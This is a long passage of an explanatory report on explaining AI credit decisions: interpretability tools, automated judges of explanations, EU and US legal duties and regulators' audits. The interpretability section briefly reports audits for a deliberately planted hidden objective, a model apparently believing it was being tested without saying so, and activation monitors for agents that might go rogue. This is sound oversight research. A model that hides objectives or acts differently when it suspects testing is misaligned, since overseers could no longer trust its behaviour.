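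An explanation can pass this test and still give advice that fails when followed exactly. When Arunkumar V asked the same three models what to change and ran their exact suggestions through the rules, 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval, while 25% to 34% were recourse-valid. Some cited the right facts but proposed the wrong values. The lender has the rules, so it can run this check on every letter before sending it.

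The study simplified the real rules and gave every combination of circumstances equal weight, so its figures don't show how many real applicants get bad advice. It also used a language model to identify which facts each explanation cited, although the model's labels agreed well with a person's labels on a sample. The central result doesn't depend on those labels, because the rules alone determine whether one reason can be enough.

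### Judging thousands of explanations

A lender that sends 10,000 generated letters a year can't have an expert check them all. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about this problem. Those in industry almost always used automated judges, because people were too slow. One professor compared the automated scores with people's ratings of a small sample, which at least shows whether the scores can be trusted at all. Another interviewee said reading a sample was "not very satisfactory".

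Automated scores can miss obvious failures. Hossain and colleagues used three scores for explanations of answers about images. Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims that a second model confirms from the image. Concept attribution is the share of relevant objects that the explanation mentions. Contrastiveness measures how far the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives:

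contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

In one example, a model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic instead of competitive. Its explanation got full marks for concept attribution because it mentioned the cow and the sheep. Contrastiveness was only 0.48, because the explanation's support scored 0.915 for the wrong answer and 0.995 for the right one. A company that looked only at concept attribution would have rated the explanation perfect.

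Hossain and colleagues then built a tool that lets people filter explanations by several scores at once and see how each score was produced. In ten minutes, 16 participants flagged an average of 2.4 possible problems when using the tool and 1.7 when using a spreadsheet-style display. Most participants were PhD students, and nobody verified that the problems they flagged were real. They opened only about six examples each, so which ones they chose matters a great deal.

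A language model can judge explanations, but how well it does so depends on what it is asked. Arunkumar V had three models rate explanations of refusals from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings were barely better than guessing at separating explanations that offered recourse from the rest (AUC of 56 to 62 points). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 97 points and Gemma-4-31B scored 92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 67. The lender should test any judge on cases with known answers and ask it about the outcome that matters to the applicant.

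### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer of the network updates the list. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record these numbers, but they have no labels showing what they represent. Researchers interpret them in three main ways.

The simplest is a probe, a small formula that looks for one fact in the activations. Suppose the risk officer worries that the note-writing model works out an applicant's sex from her bank statements. The engineer records the activations for 1,000 statements from women and 1,000 from men, and fits the formula

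p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Here p is the estimated chance that the account holder is a woman. If the probe is usually right about new statements, the activations contain information about sex.

That doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, the engineer can remove the direction w from the activations and see whether the recommendations change. She should also fit the same kind of formula to the words of the statements. If that formula does equally well, the probe may only be detecting entries such as maternity pay, which would be in the activations whether or not the model had drawn any conclusion from them. A probe is also limited to the information that someone chose to look for.

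A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of suspicions. It learns a large collection of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern and the matching z is its strength, which is zero for most patterns at any one token. During training, the software minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty for using many patterns. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a label, such as "late payments". The label is a guess, which they can test by predicting where the pattern will appear in new text, or by switching the pattern off and watching the output. The sum only approximates the model's activity, so part of that activity stays unexplained.

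A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May, translates activations into ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns a list of activations into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. The two train together to reduce the error:

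error = ‖h − rebuild(describe(h))‖²

If a description leaves out something important, the numbers should be hard to rebuild from it. The tool could show the lender facts that the model has inferred about an applicant but not written down. In tests, the descriptions mentioned users' gender or occupation when the model could infer them from context.

However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding of the numbers and does not directly reward true descriptions. A description could contain a false detail and still help with the rebuilding. The descriptions also read well, and a reviewer may find them convincing for that reason, as he does the model's own stated reasons.

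### Checking these tools against known answers

Researchers can check these tools on a model with a known secret, much as they test attribution methods on hand-built networks. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March 25* describes an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. A team with only customer-level access failed to find it. Another team succeeded without a sparse autoencoder, but it had the training data and could write the start of the model's replies. Researchers later compared eight techniques and ranked analyzing the data and analyzing the sparse autoencoder's patterns as the most effective. These researchers already knew the hidden objective, which makes searching for it much easier.

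The exercise shows that inside access can be very valuable, but it does not show that the auditors needed a sparse autoencoder. Finding a pattern also depends on the person reading the list. In the auditing task from Guo and colleagues' study, the patterns contained nearly all the information the auditor needed, but the auditor made little use of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool in a similar way. AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and they could succeed without the model's training data. The descriptions also became more informative during training in all three models tested.

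They also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. This finding had no planted answer to check against, so they tested it with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. The lender should also check descriptions independently. If, according to a description, the model has noticed the applicant's pregnancy, the engineer should change the entries that reveal it and see whether the recommendation changes.

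### Use in companies

The companies that build language models have moved towards practical uses of these tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. His team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, including finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in its writing.

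Lindsey is concerned that models will write out less of their thinking, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well, so a company shouldn't rely on one of them as its only safeguard.

Banks have started to experiment with reading the internal activity of AI agents. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research setup that uses this activity to flag when an agent is about to do something risky. Two of the bank's quantitative analysts, Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, have published a technical paper on the approach, *Beyond the black box* (2026), and discussed it in a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026). The setup shows that a large bank takes the idea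 seriously, but because it is still research, it doesn't show that the method works on live customer decisions.

A monitor like this can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. If the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,090 alarms, and only 90 of them will be real. The bank could use the alarms to decide which actions a person checks first, but it shouldn't block every flagged payment or assume that an unflagged one is safe. An alarm also doesn't explain a decision to a customer.

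Many lenders can't use these tools because they rent a language model over the internet and never see its activations. They could switch to a model with downloadable weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models. A small lender would still need an engineer who can run the tools and test the results. Otherwise it would have to ask the supplier to do the monitoring and rely on the supplier's assurances, as most UK financial firms already do for their third-party AI systems.

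## Meeting the legal duties to explain

A lender may have a legal duty to explain its decisions even if it can't explain its own software. In the EU, up to four duties may apply: one under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one under the new Consumer Credit Directive and two under the AI Act. In the US, the main duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and Regulation B sets out the details.

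| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | Trigger | Required content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for an automated decision, to the affected person | Her request | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences for her | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender, to the consumer | Her request, if the credit assessment involved automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
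| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the deployer | Supplying a high-risk AI system | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | A decision based on a high-risk system that seriously affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the decision, and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 at the earliest in practice |
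| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | A refusal of credit or another adverse action | The specific, principal reasons | The 1970s |

### When a decision counts as automated

The GDPR duty depends on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly serious way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

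The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's score automatically, and a bank employee then refused her a loan. SCHUFA could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the bank could argue that a person had made the decision. If both arguments had succeeded, neither company would have had to explain the score under this part of the GDPR.

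The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score (wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons). The credit agency therefore has to justify the score, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

Our lender calculates its own score and has an employee confirm the result, so the ruling doesn't directly settle its case. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities are more relevant, and under them a human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. A senior loan officer who reads the file and sometimes overrules the formula would probably meet that standard, but a clerk who can only pass the result on would not.

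A lender that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore record how often they overrule the score. If they have accepted all of the last 2,000 scores, the lender will have trouble showing that they make the decisions.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to say no more than it already had.

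In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. But the score it showed her indicated very good credit standing, which made the operator's refusal even harder for her to understand.

CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new. She went to court again, and this time the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things:

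- the personal data the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

For our applicant, the third item would be +30 for income, −24 for debt and +4 for years in the job. These equal her Shapley values with a baseline of zero. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its account was true.

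The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The CJEU answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### What counts as meaningful information

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the introductory text, but not in Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the same phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover general information that companies must provide without a request. Some lawyers therefore concluded that a general description of the system would always be enough.

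In *Right to explanation*, Radtke describes this argument and replies that it would be pointless to send a person the general description again when she asks about her own case after a decision. The CJEU agreed that she is entitled to more, finding that Article 15(1)(h) gives her a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. A global explanation of the lender's formula would therefore not be enough without a local one.

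The judges started with the word "meaningful", which has different senses in the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch text uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one a word for "relevant", and the Spanish one a word that stresses importance. The English and German words can mean either "understandable" or "valuable". The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't choose the least demanding one.

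They then reasoned that the information is meant to help a person contest a decision, which she can't do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

A company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't refuse to explain because its system is complex. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judges don't use the term.

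The lender's one-line formula is a borderline case. Some applicants would understand it more easily than a page of text, while others would find it no help. In the FCA's experiment, showing people the exact decision rule made it harder for them to spot flaws.

The judges separated the right to an explanation from the right to see one's data. The opening words of Article 15(1) entitle a person to her data so that she can check whether they are correct. That right may be the more valuable one for our applicant, because she could use it to get the list of debts she needs to find the doubled loan.

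They also dealt with the contradiction between CK's good score and the operator's decision to refuse her. If the agency sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she is entitled to see that profile and to have the agency explain why the results differ.

Companies normally have one month to answer a request, or up to three for complex cases, and usually can't charge for it. They can refuse abusive requests. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that a request may be abusive if the person makes it only to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her has a different purpose.

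### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had decided for itself that its trade secret outweighed CK's right to an explanation. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company can no longer do that. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it has to give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not withhold everything.

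Austria had a law that generally denied people access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't fix the result in advance when EU law requires a decision on each case.

Suppose our lender considers the weights in its formula secret. It would have to show the formula to the authority. The authority might decide that the applicant should see her data, learn which facts raise or lower her score, and get a few counterfactuals, but not see the weights. With the real formula, the authority could also check whether the lender's explanation was true, which the applicant can't do.

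### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involved automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

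For our applicant, this is probably a stronger basis than the GDPR. The lender can avoid Article 22 by showing that its reviewers really decide, but that argument doesn't help it here. The explanation must also cover the risks of the automated processing, which the GDPR article doesn't mention. One obvious risk is that the software may count a loan twice.

The directive covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. EU countries had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The applicant would normally have to rely on her own country's law, so she may have a weaker claim if her country is late.

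### The AI Act and the question of dates

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is one of them. Systems for detecting financial fraud are an exception, so the lender's tool for flagging suspicious payments is probably not classed as high-risk.

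Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the deployer can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. Where applicable, these must describe how the system can help explain its output. The applicant gets nothing directly from this article, but a lender that buys its scoring software could cite the article to demand more than the supplier's assurances. A lender that builds its own formula is both provider and deployer, so it gains little.

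Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Radtke therefore thinks the GDPR leaves Article 86 with limited scope, although it could still be important for explaining the AI system's role.

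He also finds no significant difference in scope between the two rights, which seems too strong. Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if they aren't solely automated. It could therefore help someone whose case was actually decided by a human reviewer, such as a student or job applicant, who can't use the Consumer Credit Directive. But it covers only systems on the Annex III list. Many AI medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose scan is read by such a device would have no right under Article 86.

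Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, though this is hard to work out from the amended Act. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with some exceptions. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The exceptions do not include Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

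However, Article 86 applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. On one reading, no Annex III system will legally be high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. On another, Annex III already identifies the systems clearly enough for Article 86 to apply before then, and the EU could have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to.

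The amended Article 111(2) makes the second reading hard to sustain in practice. For high-risk systems already in use before the rules in Chapter III start to apply, the Act covers operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every credit-scoring system in use today predates the December 2027 start date, so an applicant refused now would probably lose a claim based on Article 86 alone. A court could still disagree, especially since Article 111(2) refers to a single starting date for Chapter III, while Article 113 gives several.

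A private lender that keeps its current system without significant changes could stay exempt from Article 86 for years after December 2027, while a competitor that launches a new system would have to comply. This gives lenders a reason to keep old models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the US

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to all credit decisions, whatever technology the lender uses, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that a computer made the decision. It covers refusals, closed accounts, unfavourable changes to existing accounts and refusals to raise a credit limit. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and must either include the reasons or tell her how to get them.

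Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for denying credit to be specific and to include the principal ones. "You did not reach our pass mark" is not enough, and neither is a reference to the lender's internal policies. According to the official interpretations of the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender also can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

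These requirements put faithfulness ahead of plausibility. The official interpretations give "age of automobile" as an example of a reason the lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness. A lender would break the rule by giving a more convincing reason that the model didn't use.

But the explanation can be very short. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Listing "length of employment" could be enough, without telling her that the lender recorded one year or how many years she would have needed.

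The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, applied these rules to AI in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders can't use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. The CFPB also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate.

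The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency's head wrote that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal didn't repeal ECOA or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But borrowers can no longer count on the CFPB to enforce the law in line with the circular.

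The CFPB has also amended Regulation B, and the changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with discrimination rather than notices, but a lender should still check its notices against the current text.

From January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 will require a plain-language explanation within 30 days. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has expressly included loan servicing and debt collection in its definition of consumer financial services. Borrowers may therefore be able to use the law after receiving a loan, for example if a company uses AI to decide how to handle their missed payments.

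### Testing the two explanations of the loan refusal

The main reason for our applicant's refusal came out as her years in the job when she was compared with the average applicant, but as her income when she was compared with approved applicants of her own age. Suppose the lender sent her only the attributions from one of these comparisons.

Neither explanation would be likely to satisfy the GDPR. Both show her which data the lender used, but not the procedure it "actually applied", which was to add up points and compare the total with a pass mark of 60. The explanation software compared her with other applicants only after the lender had made its decision. She also wouldn't learn that there was a pass mark or how far below it she was.

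The comparison with people her own age would also lead her to assume that the lender had used her age in the decision, although the formula doesn't include it. That makes the comparison worse than the first explanation at showing her which of her data the lender used.

A few sentences would work better than either set of numbers: "We give points for income and for years in your job, and subtract points for debts. You need 60 points and had 50. With debts of 7,000 euros, you would have passed." This covers the procedure, the data and the kind of what-if statement that the CJEU suggested might be acceptable, though a national court would make the final decision on whether it is sufficient.

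The official US interpretations describe two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the principal reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results to one of these.

Suppose the applicants who only just passed have an average income of 35, debts of 11 and two years in the job, which gives them 61 points. The table compares the two official methods with the other baselines.

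| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Years in job | Acceptable in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −10 | −4 | −20 | Yes |
| Applicants who only just passed | −5 | −2 | −4 | Yes |
| Approved applicants of her age | −15 | −2 | −4 | Probably, because the order is the same as in the row above |
| Zero for every feature | +30 | −24 | +4 | No |

The two official methods give different main reasons for the same refusal, but this matters less because a lender can list several reasons. A notice that gave both her income and her length of employment would probably be acceptable under either method. If the lender used the comparison with people her age and listed only income, it would risk leaving out a principal reason. With the zero baseline, it would list only her debts, which both official methods rank last.

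The sample letter to Ms Novak would do reasonably well in the EU, especially with an added sentence about how the score works. It would probably fail in the US because it lists changes that would have got her the loan but expressly doesn't say which facts counted most against her. An American lender would need to add a line such as "The main reasons were your short time in your job and your income."

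Even that line wouldn't help her find the loan that the lender counted twice, because it describes the formula accurately but doesn't mention debt. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may help. It requires lenders to disclose when they relied on outside information, and it lets someone refused because of a credit report get a copy and dispute mistakes in it. But if the lender's own software made the mistake, the credit report would be correct and wouldn't show it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a similar gap for rental records, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

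PYMNTS also reports a Federal Reserve warning that employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. The points a formula gives for years in a job could be an example. A notice that gives "length of employment" as a reason is accurate, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the formula disadvantages young people.

### Whether the EU ruling gives people real power

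The Dun & Bradstreet ruling can fairly be called a hollow victory. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. She won a final judgment in Austria in 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna for the local court to decide what information she should receive.

The ruling also leaves open how much detail is enough. The judges did not adopt the expert's list, and a company can argue that a short counterfactual meets the duty. The CJEU requires an explanation that helps people contest decisions, but it suggests counterfactuals, which can't show that a refusal was wrong, according to proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues. A counterfactual may still be enough to justify a review.

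A more serious weakness is that the affected person often can't check whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked about this because it had signs that the agency's information was false. The CJEU gave CK a right to see her data and to have the contradiction explained, but not a general right to the formula or to other people's scores. A company could send a plausible but unfaithful explanation without most applicants finding out.

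Under the ruling, a company can't refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its model is too complex, that it has a trade secret or that a national law generally protects such secrets. If it claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to an authority or court that can compare the explanation with the real system. The authority can also demand information on its own initiative and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

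So the ruling probably gives more power to authorities and consumer organisations than to individuals acting alone. Its value depends on whether an authority has the time and skill to examine a model after a complaint.

### Whether the research answers the legal question

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area requires different properties, and that existing methods didn't fully provide them. The biggest shortcomings were in correctness (faithfulness to the model) and in estimates of confidence in an explanation.

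Both legal systems require accurate explanations. The EU requires the principles "actually applied", and the US requires the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a simple formula could meet the US standard with a little arithmetic. A lender that uses a complex model could test only indirectly whether the reasons it gives are the ones the model used. If it took those reasons from a language model's written note, it could easily send the applicant an inaccurate notice.

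These methods also can't provide everything the law requires. Shapley values can't show whether a reviewer had the authority to overrule the score, and LIME can't show where the figure for the applicant's debts came from. Under Article 86, a deployer has to describe the AI system's role in the decision, and that role depends on how the lender organises its work. The lender can find this out by asking its reviewers how they use the score and checking their answers against the files.

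## What regulators can check, and proposals to improve it

A regulator has powers that an applicant lacks, but its findings depend on what it can access at the lender. Sometimes it sees only the letters that applicants receive. In other cases, it may also be able to read the lender's documents, run test applications through the system, or examine the model and its data.

### Four levels of access

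A regulator can tell from the letters alone whether the lender gives specific reasons. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers whether a regulator, or customers who pool their letters, could also verify the explanations by comparing them with the decisions across many cases. They could in principle, but checking a local explanation this way requires other applicants who closely resemble the person who received it, and there may not be any when the model uses dozens of features.

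The task is easier if the lender has said what type of model it uses. Suppose it says that its formula only adds and subtracts points, but it also applies the 6-point penalty to people who earn less than 35,000 euros and have less than two years in the job. Our applicant's letter would then list three ways she could have been approved: an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 4,000 euros, or 3.5 years in the job. For her, 10,000 euros more income has the same effect as 8,000 euros less debt. In letters to refused applicants with longer service, 10,000 euros more income would have the same effect as only 5,000 euros less debt. No formula that only adds and subtracts points could produce both kinds of letter, so the regulator would know that the lender had left something out.

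Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. The VC dimension for weighted sums of three features is four. If the letters together imply a pattern that the stated family cannot produce, the lender has misdescribed something. If the lender states no limits on its model or its explanation method, any set of letters could be honest.

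The lender's documents show who approved the model, which baseline the explanation software uses and how often reviewers overrule the score. A regulator might discover from them that the lender changed its baseline a month after young applicants started to complain. But the documents describe the system as the lender believes it to be, so they omit errors the lender hasn't noticed, such as a loan that the software counts twice.

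If the regulator can submit test applications, it can check a letter directly by entering our applicant's details with debts of 7 and seeing whether the system approves her. It can also submit the same application with twenty different postcodes to find out whether a blacklist overrides the formula, as long as the tests go through the whole system and not just the formula.

Testing for unfairness takes more applications. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an examiner choose the test data independently and measure fairness directly. One measure, demographic parity, compares approval rates between groups. Another, equal opportunity, compares them only among people who would repay, which is harder to measure because nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid.

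Suppose applicants the same age as ours average a score of 62 and two years in their job, compared with 84 and six years for all applicants. The regulator adds four years to each young applicant's time in the job and resubmits the files. Their average score rises by 16 points, so time in the job accounts for 16 points of the 22-point gap. The lender now has to defend the formula, though this result doesn't prove it unlawful.

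Queries can still miss the doubled loan. If the regulator types in debts of 6, the system scores them correctly, because the mistake happens when the software reads the credit register. To catch it, the test has to start from a raw credit record.

With the code and the training data, the regulator's staff can find the line that counts the loan twice. They can also retrain a complex model with other settings and see how much its decisions change. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, obtain source code. Bordt and colleagues agree that full access allows powerful tests but doubt that an examiner would have the staff to rework a system built by a large team.

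| Fault | Letters | Documents | Test queries | Model and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software counts a loan twice | Only if the letter lists each debt and someone checks the list | Only if someone has reported it | Only if the test starts from raw credit records | Yes |
| A postcode blacklist overrides the formula | Perhaps, if many applicants compare letters | Only if the lender wrote it down | Yes, if the test covers the whole system | Yes, if the regulator also gets the business rules |
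| The lender chose a convenient baseline | No | Yes, if the lender recorded the change | No | It shows the baseline, but not why the lender chose it |
| Points for years in the job disadvantage young people | No | Only if the lender tested for it | Yes | Yes |

### Why the lender's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose the regulator investigates the effect on young people, and the lender submits its explanations of a thousand refusals in its defence. Bordt and colleagues argue that such evidence has very little value. They distinguish cooperative settings, where an engineer wants a true explanation in order to fix a model, from adversarial ones, where a lender facing a complaint would prefer an explanation that nobody can use against it.

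This matters more if, as Bordt and colleagues argue, a complex model's decision has no single correct explanation that the regulator could compare with the lender's. The lender picks the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the baseline. Each choice can be reasonable and still change the main reason, as the choice of baseline did for our applicant. The lender can then submit whichever defensible explanation looks most harmless.

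In their experiments on a German credit dataset with 20 features, a typical complex model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their Shapley values could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. In a third test, the Shapley values of a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. A regulator who saw only those values might not notice that a model had learned nothing.

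A regulator has to query the system to check whether its explanations have anything to do with its decisions. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator that can query the system should ignore the explanations and test the decisions.

Hinns and colleagues studied whether an auditor could at least catch a firm that breaks its own rules. In one of their examples, a lender tells Alice that she needed to earn 10,000 more and work two more years. It doesn't tell her that changing only her gender would also have reversed the decision. The lender had said that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so it has cherry-picked. Formally, a firm states its models, its explanation methods and a way of scoring explanations, and an explanation e for person x counts as cherry-picked if

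rank(e) > 1

among all the explanations that those models and methods can produce for x, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

They then played both the firm and the auditor on a dataset about incomes. The firm said it chose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the firm's code and could rerun everything. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the stated rule, but eight of the first hundred were not. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would have about a 43% chance of finding no violations, and would need to check 36 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

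General quality scores did not help identify runs that avoided sensitive features. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by the firm's own standard. Rerunning the disclosed code also can't show what else the firm tried and discarded.

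### What the explanation is still good for

Bordt and colleagues limit their argument to cases where interests conflict, and they accept that explanations can help where everyone wants the same thing. Doctors and the makers of their software often do, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends the use of explanations in medicine against several critics. But the makers' interests can change within months, for example if a manufacturer has to defend in court a heatmap that it helped a hospital understand.

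A regulator enforcing a law that requires lenders to give applicants true reasons has to check those reasons as well as the decisions. A counterfactual is the easiest kind of explanation to check, because one query shows whether the applicant would have been approved with debts of 7. If the lender has promised to honour that figure for six months, it also has a reason not to lie, because it would have to approve an applicant who reached the figure in that time.

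How much an explanation reveals depends on what the regulator already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out more ways the model might treat other people than the prediction alone does. Suppose the lender discloses our applicant's score and LIME's weights of 1, −2 and 4. A regulator that knows the model is a weighted sum can work out everyone's score, but if the model could be anything, the weights reveal almost nothing about the next applicant. The paper concludes that common post hoc explanations are not informative without strong assumptions about the model. It also conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple.

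### Supervision in practice

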